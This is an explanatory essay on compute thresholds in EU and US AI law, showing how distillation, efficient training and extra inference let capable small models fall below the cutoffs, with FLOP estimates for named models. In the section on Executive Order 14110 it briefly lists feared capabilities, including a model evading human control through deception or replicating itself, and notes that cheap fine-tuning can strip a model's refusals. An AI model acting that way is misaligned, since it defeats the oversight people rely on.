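# Compute thresholds in AI law and the capable small models they leave out

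## Training compute, legal cutoffs and how small models become capable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored with a decimal point. Several laws set a cutoff on this total, which researchers call a compute threshold, to decide which models' developers have safety duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, set its main threshold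 at 10^26, and state laws in California and New York use the same figure.

Training compute was a fair rough guide to a model's ability when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. It is a worse guide now because developers can also train a small model on a large one's output, find a more efficient way to train, or let a finished model do more computation for each answer. Each of these makes a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its own training compute. How much this matters depends on which operations a law counts and whether lawmakers have a better measure.

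### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the computer runs through the parameters once and does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Engineers call this a forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. Each training token therefore costs about 6N operations, and a training run over D tokens costs:

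C ≈ 6 × N × D

Generating text needs only the forward pass, so a finished model spends about 2N operations on each token it produces.

These estimates go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. The European Commission (2025) applies the training formula to several small models in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but a higher total, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

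The formula is an approximation that leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25. Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger adjustment because they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, so the compute count can be far lower than the model's full size would suggest.

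Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a single chip would take about a thousand years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand chips would take a little over five weeks. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues examined, the hardware estimate and the formula differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the legal cutoffs are a factor of ten apart.

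### Why lawmakers chose this number

The main reason is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the size of a training run and how well the resulting model predicts text. One common form is:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L is the model's average prediction error, E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Adding parameters or tokens lowers the error and increases the compute. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower error, as the scaling laws predict. Lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and more capable models can do more harm when someone misuses them. Each of these links is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds,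 call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it used only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

A developer can also estimate training compute before a run starts, because it has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens before spending millions on the run. It knows the actual figure well before release. Test results come later, and regulators who want models protected from theft during training need a number early.

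Compute is also expensive, which keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million and 10^26 roughly $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a fairly optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. Few universities or start-ups train at that scale. A cloud company can also confirm how many chip-hours a customer used without seeing the model itself. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a critical essay, says the appeal of counting operations is that it makes AI legible to the state, so officials can watch the powerful models and mostly leave the others alone.

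Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to dodge because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that cuts its compute ends up with a weaker model. They regard better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That seems right about developers' motives, but a model below the cutoff stays outside the rule whether its developer was avoiding regulation or just saving money.

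Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, set out three problems for compute-based policy in an article written with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. First, operations differ in how much they add to a model's capability, so a small amount of late training can matter more than a much larger amount of early training. Second, developers use a great deal of computation outside the model's own training, for instance on teacher models, generated text and reward models, which grade answers during training. Third, a model's capabilities after release depend on its tools and on how much computation its users pay for. Epoch AI worries that compute metrics capture a shrinking share of what makes models capable, though it does not conclude that they are useless.

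### Distillation

Distillation is the training of a smaller model, the student, on the outputs or internal scores of a larger one, the teacher. Take the sentence "The capital of France is". In ordinary training the student sees that the next word in the text is "Paris", and training pushes its probability for "Paris" up and everything else down. In distillation the teacher processes the sentence first and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: most of it to "Paris", a little to "a" or "located", almost none to "banana". The student then trains to match the whole list. If t(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and s(a) is the student's, training minimises:

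−Σ t(a) × log s(a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The list carries more information than the single correct word, including which wrong words were nearly right. That is one explanation of why distillation works, though researchers have not agreed on one.

In a simpler variant, the teacher generates text, such as worked solutions or sample conversations, and the student trains on it as ordinary text, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Epoch AI classifies this as synthetic data rather than distillation, but it raises the same problem of how to count compute, since much of the useful computation happened in another model.

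An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Both models are small by present standards, so the figures are little evidence of how closely a compressed version of a current model can match the original.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own prediction error. A better teacher usually makes a better student, but if the teacher gets too far ahead, the student can no longer imitate it well and ends up worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

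The most useful finding for the law is that distillation takes less compute than ordinary training only if the student's training budget stays below a certain size and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always catches up. Someone who has to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the small model directly. Distillation still depends on the teacher's computation, but a developer can do that computation once, or use a teacher somebody else trained, and then reuse the result. The experiments measured prediction error on English web text with fairly small models, so the exact budgets at which ordinary training catches up may not carry over to the largest systems, but a teacher can be reused whatever those budgets are.

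### A teacher, a student and three totals

Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute used in distillation into the student's training, the teacher's work for the student and the teacher's own training. Their method lets an analyst include or leave out each of the two teacher terms. A law's counting rule likewise specifies whether the operations in each teacher term count.

Suppose a teacher model has 10^12 parameters and trains on 5 × 10^13 tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and the American cutoff. The teacher then generates 10^12 tokens of training text at 2 × 10^12 FLOP each, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model with 8 × 10^9 parameters trains on 10^13 tokens, a mix of the teacher's text and ordinary text. Its training takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

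| Operations in the count | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 4.8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| The student's training and the generated text | about 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The student's training, the generated text and the teacher's training | about 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The student's own training used about a twentieth of the compute set by the European cutoff of 10^25, and about 1/200 of that set by the American one. Including the compute used to generate the text makes the total five times larger, which is still a quarter of the European cutoff. The total exceeds both cutoffs only when it includes the teacher's training, which then accounts for more than 99% of it.

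The middle total depends a lot on how the developer distills the student. If the teacher generated about 4.8 trillion tokens instead of one trillion, generating that text and training the student would together take 10^25 operations. If the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities on all 10^13 training tokens, the teacher would have to process every token, which would take 2 × 10^25 operations. A rule that counted this work would then put the student over the European cutoff, even without counting the teacher's training. Two students of the same size and similar ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the cutoff because their developers distilled them differently.

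A teacher's training compute could be counted toward its student's total because, as Epoch AI argues, it largely determines what the student can learn. But the same teacher may serve millions of users and be used to train twenty students. Adding its full 3 × 10^26 operations to each student's total would count them twenty times, and would add as much for a weak student as for a strong one. Erben and colleagues also doubt that anyone can work out how much a teacher's training compute contributes to the quality of the text it produces. Where the teacher stays fixed, they recommend counting only the operations it performs for the student. Developers who use another company's model as a teacher often have no way of knowing how much compute its training took.

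### More efficient training

Distillation shifts computation to another model, whereas better training methods reduce the total needed. Developers clean and select their data or change the architecture so that fewer parameters are active for each token. They also train small models for much longer than older recipes advised. The usual rule of thumb for getting the lowest error from a fixed compute budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, while the student in the example gets 1,250. Training it for this long yields less improvement per operation, but produces a small model that is cheap to run and more capable than it would be with 20 tokens per parameter.

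Late-stage training can improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on high-quality synthetic data. The extra training took about 2% of the original training compute. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The additional training used about a fifth of the base model's compute, so a count of total operations would rise by only about 20%.

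Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answers. Erben and colleagues note that smaller models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. A narrow gain in a dangerous field can matter to a regulator, but it doesn't show that the small model has caught up in general.

Researchers summarise this kind of progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Current estimates include about 3x and about 6x, and one outlier is much higher. At a yearly factor of r, the compute needed falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years, which is about 2.1 years at 3x, 1.3 years at 6x and less than a year at any rate above 10x.

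These rates are fast relative to the legal cutoffs. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 in about one to two years. After three years, it would take 3.7 × 10^24 at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10^23 at the faster one. The latter is slightly less than the compute used for the student's own training in the example, and it doesn't require a teacher.

The uncertainty is large, however. Erben and colleagues warn that experiments at the scale of the biggest models cost too much to run, so there is little evidence at that scale, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly rather than steadily each year. Some of the spread in estimates probably comes from what the researchers measure. Estimates based on test scores include gains from distillation and late-stage training, while those based only on prediction error in early training miss most of them. The difference between efficiency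 gains of 3x and 6x a year matters for policy because training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues judge that this growth still outpaces efficiency gains, which is true at 3x but not at 6x.

Epoch AI argues that lowering the legal cutoffs every so often probably won't be enough, because the whole process of making a model is changing and nobody has good measurements of how much each part contributes. It says lawmakers could keep up this way if efficiency in early training were the only thing changing.

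### More computation for each answer

A model can also become more capable after training by generating a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Each extra token takes about two operations per parameter, and these operations don't count toward training compute.

Small models have an advantage here because they use less compute per token. The student in the example needs 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token and the teacher needs 2 × 10^12, so the student can make 125 attempts at an answer with the compute the teacher uses for one of the same length. Extra attempts help a lot when there is a reliable way to recognise a good answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. They help much less when nobody can tell which attempts are good, and not at all when the student never gets the answer right.

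OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made large gains with this approach. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, which it was probably built on. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, up from 50%. These gains reflect both better training and longer answers, so they don't show the effect of longer answers alone. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's early training, which would have raised the total only slightly.

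Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product for its Claude models, gives a model access to software and databases, and Epoch AI cites it as a case where design choices added capability without more training. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the person who adds the tools and pays for the longer answers may have no connection to the developer that trained it.

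## Which models fall above and below the cutoffs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes enough about its models for outsiders to count the operations. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The formula then gives:

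6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European cutoff and a thirtieth of the American one. The hardware figures are consistent with this total. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which implies about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, slightly more than the peak speed of the older A100. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

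In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other open-weight models and came close to two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that the closed models each took more than ten times as much compute as V3, but it based both estimates on test scores, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a given score requires. Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison because Meta published its size and training data. It took nearly twelve times as much compute as V3 but scored lower in DeepSeek's tests.

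### The R1 models of January 2025

DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model (the model as it stood after pre-training) into a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. The experimental version, R1-Zero, accounts for 101,000 of those hours, or just under 4% of V3's total. Epoch AI's figure of a fifth of the base model's compute for R1-Zero's extra training therefore looks too high. Chips also tend to do fewer operations an hour when they generate text than when they train on it, so the true share of compute is probably even lower.

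DeepSeek then used R1 to produce training data for other models. It had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 worked solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions, many of them from V3's training set. The resulting 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained six existing open-weight models on this data, making two or three passes through it. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these six models, though it expected that doing so would improve them further.

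This extra training took only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the student with 32 billion parameters and about 10^20 for the smallest student, which is roughly half of what a single A100 can do in a week at its peak. Nearly all the compute used to make these models went into the original pre-training by Alibaba and Meta. Epoch AI gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, which implies about 18 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version on the same amount of text, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

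The student stays below the cutoff even when the teacher's compute is included. Creating the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran as fast as they did in V3's pre-training. R1's own training, including V3's, adds about 3.5 × 10^24. That brings the total to around 7 × 10^24, still below 10^25. A rule that counted the teacher's training would have covered the student in the previous section's invented example, but it would miss this one because the teacher was also below the cutoff.

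DeepSeek published these scores:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 16.0% | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 53.8% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
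| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on all three tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but far below it in science and programming. The comparison favors the students because they write out long reasoning before they answer, which neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Still, giving GPT-4o more attempts did not close the gap in mathematics. When DeepSeek took its most common answer from 64 attempts, its score rose only to 13.4%. A fairer comparison is with o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than o1-mini on these tests but lower in a separate programming contest.

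DeepSeek also trained a model without a teacher, putting the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempted answers per step. This model scored 47.0% in mathematics, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and did worse on the other tests too. DeepSeek says this method needs enormous computing power. Counting only the operations used to train each model itself would therefore rank the weaker model higher.

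Newer models have long since overtaken every model in the table, but these results show how quickly an open-weight model could catch up at the time. R1 appeared in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first o1 model, and matched the December 2024 version of o1 in competition mathematics (79.8% to 79.2%). It trailed o1 by four points in graduate-level science and by 17 on short factual questions. DeepSeek ran the tests on R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. On 24 January 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, in the ranking that adjusts for writing style.

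### Open-weight models of 2026

The larger model in DeepSeek's next generation is close to the European cutoff. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion with 13 billion active. DeepSeek says on the model card that it trained both on "more than 32T" tokens. V4-Flash's training compute comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3's, because so few of its parameters are active.

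V4-Pro's training compute is at least 9.4 × 10^24 operations, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell from these figures whether it exceeds 10^25. It would if the model was trained on 35 trillion tokens. The formula also slightly underestimates compute, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B. The same correction would bring V4-Pro to almost exactly 10^25, although the correction may be smaller because V4 uses less compute to relate tokens to one another.

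After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different fields, then merged their skills into one model through distillation. The final model learned from the specialists' judgements of text it had written itself. Whether V4-Pro is above the cutoff could depend on whether the specialists' training compute counts toward its total.

A few months later DeepSeek had a much smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives it 8 or 16 billion active parameters and reports that its base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's, partly because of better selection of training data. These are internal tests of base models, so they are weak evidence of how the finished products compare. If pre-training used 32 trillion tokens, the minimum for V4, it took between 1.5 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with 16 billion active parameters, the model would need more than 100 trillion tokens to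 reach the European cutoff of 10^25. On these figures, a developer that had just crossed the cutoff with one model could get back under it with the next and lose little performance.

By contrast, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is probably above the European cutoff. Its predecessor was below it. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to DeepSeek-V3. Kimi (2026) announced K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion as active. A model of that size passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used. With the 32 trillion tokens used for V4, it would reach 2 × 10^25. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach the American cutoff.

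Open-weight models can be large and exceed a cutoff. Llama 3.1 405B was well above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and so was Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10^25. A law that uses only compute treats an open model and a closed one the same if both took the same amount of compute to train.

### Small models from large laboratories

The big laboratories also make small models from their own large ones, mainly because the small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI's example is Meta's Llama 4 family, whose small and medium models learned from the much larger Behemoth. Epoch AI estimated Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the model was still in training. It also thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but it infers this from their small size.

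Generating training data with a teacher model sometimes takes a large share of the compute used to develop a new model. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on text written by GPT-4o, and generating synthetic text accounted for about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. In other cases, the teacher uses very little compute and the relationship between the models is complicated. For example, DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, then used an R1 model to teach reasoning to the final version of V3, in a stage of post-training that took 5,000 chip-hours in total.

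When the teacher is above the cutoff and belongs to the same company, a law that doesn't cover the student still applies to the company. If Meta had released Behemoth in Europe, it would have had to assess the model. It could have learned something about the smaller models from that assessment, though not everything, since a student can behave differently from its teacher. The R1 students are harder for regulators because no model in the chain was above 10^25, and because Alibaba and Meta, which had done most of the training, had no part in the distillation.

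### More models over the line each year

A growing number of models exceed the cutoffs. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models it believed were above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 it thought were below but couldn't rule out. It reviewed releases from companies with enough chips to train at that scale, then searched leaderboards and popular downloads for models that scored as well as the weaker ones known to be above the cutoff. This kind of search can find a small, efficient model with high scores, but it can't establish how much compute was used to train it unless the developer publishes the details.

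Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to build scenarios for how new models will be spread across different amounts of training compute, then count the models above each cutoff.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run expected each year from investment, the price of computing power and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay near the top. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the number of notable models above 10^26 roughly doubles every year,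 from about 30 by the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030.

The number of models above the cutoff rises so fast because the cutoff is fixed while the largest training runs grow. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, at 4.6 × 10^26. Two years of growth at the median rate would bring the largest run to nearly 10^28, and a model at the American cutoff of 10^26 would then have used about 1% as much compute as that run.

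The range around these numbers is wide. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its aggressive one gives about 80 and 528. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the training runs it projected would need an implausible amount of electricity in 2030. Both forecasts draw on the same dataset, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

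Epoch AI's counts also leave out many models because they include only notable ones. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. It counts a model as new only if it was trained from scratch, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, and the models distilled from R1 aren't counted separately.

No newer count seems to have replaced the projection. An August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, still relies on it. In it, Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects that a cutoff meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred and burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, while distilled models with similar abilities are exempt. Both complaints can be true, which makes the cutoff hard to fix by moving it. Raising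 it would exempt some of the harmless models but also more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### Estimates for named models

The table below adds a third cutoff, 10^23, which European guidance uses to help identify general-purpose models and the 2023 US order used for models trained mainly on biological data. Compute estimates based on parameter and token counts are fairly reliable. Epoch AI tested estimates based on test scores against models whose compute it knew, and found they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above Europe's 10^25 cutoff.

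The figures for the DeepSeek and Kimi models cover pre-training only, except in the rows for the R1 student. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so leaving out the rest made little difference. But Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, so the totals for the 2026 models could be noticeably higher than the figures shown.

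| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 32 billion parameters, distillation only | about 2 × 10^21 | parameters and tokens | No | No | No |
| The same student with its base model | about 3.5 × 10^24 | assumes the same data as Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 2.5 × 10^24 | parameters and minimum tokens | Yes | No | No |
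| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.5 to 3.1 × 10^24 | assumes 32 trillion tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | parameters and tokens | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | parameters and tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, known compute | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | parameters and minimum tokens | Yes | Too close to call | No |
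| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 | assumes 32 trillion tokens | Yes | Probably | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, hardware and training time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, test scores | Yes | Probably | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, test scores | Yes | Probably | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
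| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, hardware and company statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

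## The 2023 US executive order and its lower cutoff for biological models

Grok-3 is the only model in that table clearly above 10^26, the main cutoff in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also put duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

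*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do such things, even if its developer had added safeguards. Commenting on this clause in an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre writes that modifying a trained model can cost a few hundred dollars and that a little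 extra training can remove its refusals.

A company with such a model had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

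The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run those tests or to withhold a model that did badly on them.

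The order also covered planned training, so it needed a measure that companies could calculate in advance. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Because integer operations counted, developers could not lower their totals by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

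Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is roughly the peak speed of 320,000 A100 chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. A distilled model can be trained on a far smaller cluster. The 32-billion-parameter R1 student was big enough to meet the order's definition, but training it took about a thirtieth of the general cutoff, even counting the compute used for its base model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students were under the cutoff and also too small to meet the definition.

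### A cutoff for one subject

The biological cutoff was an early attempt to cover small models based on their subject matter. A biological sequence model learns from strings of letters that represent the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Researchers use such models to predict what a protein does or to design a new one. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the worry about biological design tools, a wider group that includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Someone could use these tools to design a new pathogen or toxin, or to change a dangerous DNA sequence just enough that a company screening synthetic DNA orders wouldn't recognise it.

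These models use far less compute than general ones, so a single cutoff at 10^26 would have missed all of them. The order's cutoff of 10^23 covered a few. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers described in mid-2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, its protein model of June 2024, which has 98 billion parameters. Meta's earlier ESM-2, with 15 billion parameters, was slightly below the cutoff. AlphaFold 2 used less than a tenth of the cutoff, although CSET used AlphaFold as its example of a tool that people could misuse.

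The lower cutoff covered the biological models trained with the most compute, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. The 10^26-operation threshold for general models was based on a loose but well-documented link between compute and general ability. The order gave no reason for choosing 10^23 operations for biological models, and the link is harder to establish for them. A model trained on plant proteins could use as much compute as one trained on viruses that infect people, yet pose a very different risk.

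The order also did not define its key words. "Primarily" could refer to the share of tokens, of training examples or of operations. If it means more than half of the tokens, adding other data can move a model out of the lower cutoff's scope. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of protein sequences. That takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations, which is over the biological cutoff. If the developer adds 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the total rises to 3.4 × 10^23, but sequences now make up only 43% of the data. The model's cutoff therefore rises to 10^26, even though it was trained on just as much biological data and with more than twice the compute.

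A general language model that someone later trains on DNA raises a similar problem. It is mostly a text model if all its training data counts, and if only the later training counts, it is a biological model but probably one trained with far fewer than 10^23 operations. The term "biological sequence data" is also unclear. ESM3 learned from the three-dimensional structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, and the order did not specify how to classify the structure and function data. Scientific papers about viruses are plainly not sequence data, so a chatbot that learned virology from them would have come under only the general cutoff.

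It is not even clear whether a biological model had to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition requires broad training data, a wide range of uses and tens of billions of parameters, and most biological models have none of these. If the definition did not apply, "any model" above 10^23 operations was covered, whatever its size. If it did apply, an efficient biological model with a few billion parameters was not covered, however capable it was. The first reading fits the purpose of a lower cutoff better, since the second would leave it almost nothing to cover.

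A cutoff for one subject therefore needs a measurable definition, such as a minimum number of operations spent on biological sequences, whatever else the model learned from. Developers would then have no incentive to dilute biological data with other data. Regulators must also decide how to treat a model built on someone else's, and they need evidence about which data and how much training make models in that field dangerous. Getting that evidence is the hardest part, and it requires much the same testing that a compute cutoff is meant to avoid.

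The lower cutoff also fails to exclude small developers. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory can afford. The restriction to biological models has to narrow the scope instead, so a vague definition of those models matters more than it would at 10^26, where few developers are close to the cutoff.

### What counted as training

Section 4.2 applied to a model "trained using" more than a given amount of computing power. It did not mention distillation, synthetic data or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The natural reading is that all of a model's own training counts, including fine-tuning. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars modifying an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore ends up with a model that took more than 10^26 to train, but it is unclear whether that person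 had to report it. Whether the order covered the invented student model in the first section depends on whether the teacher's training counts.

The Commerce Department sent its first mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have to report any training run above 10^26 that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The rule would have covered people and organisations in the United States, American companies' foreign branches and US citizens anywhere, so it would not have applied to DeepSeek's work in China at any cutoff.

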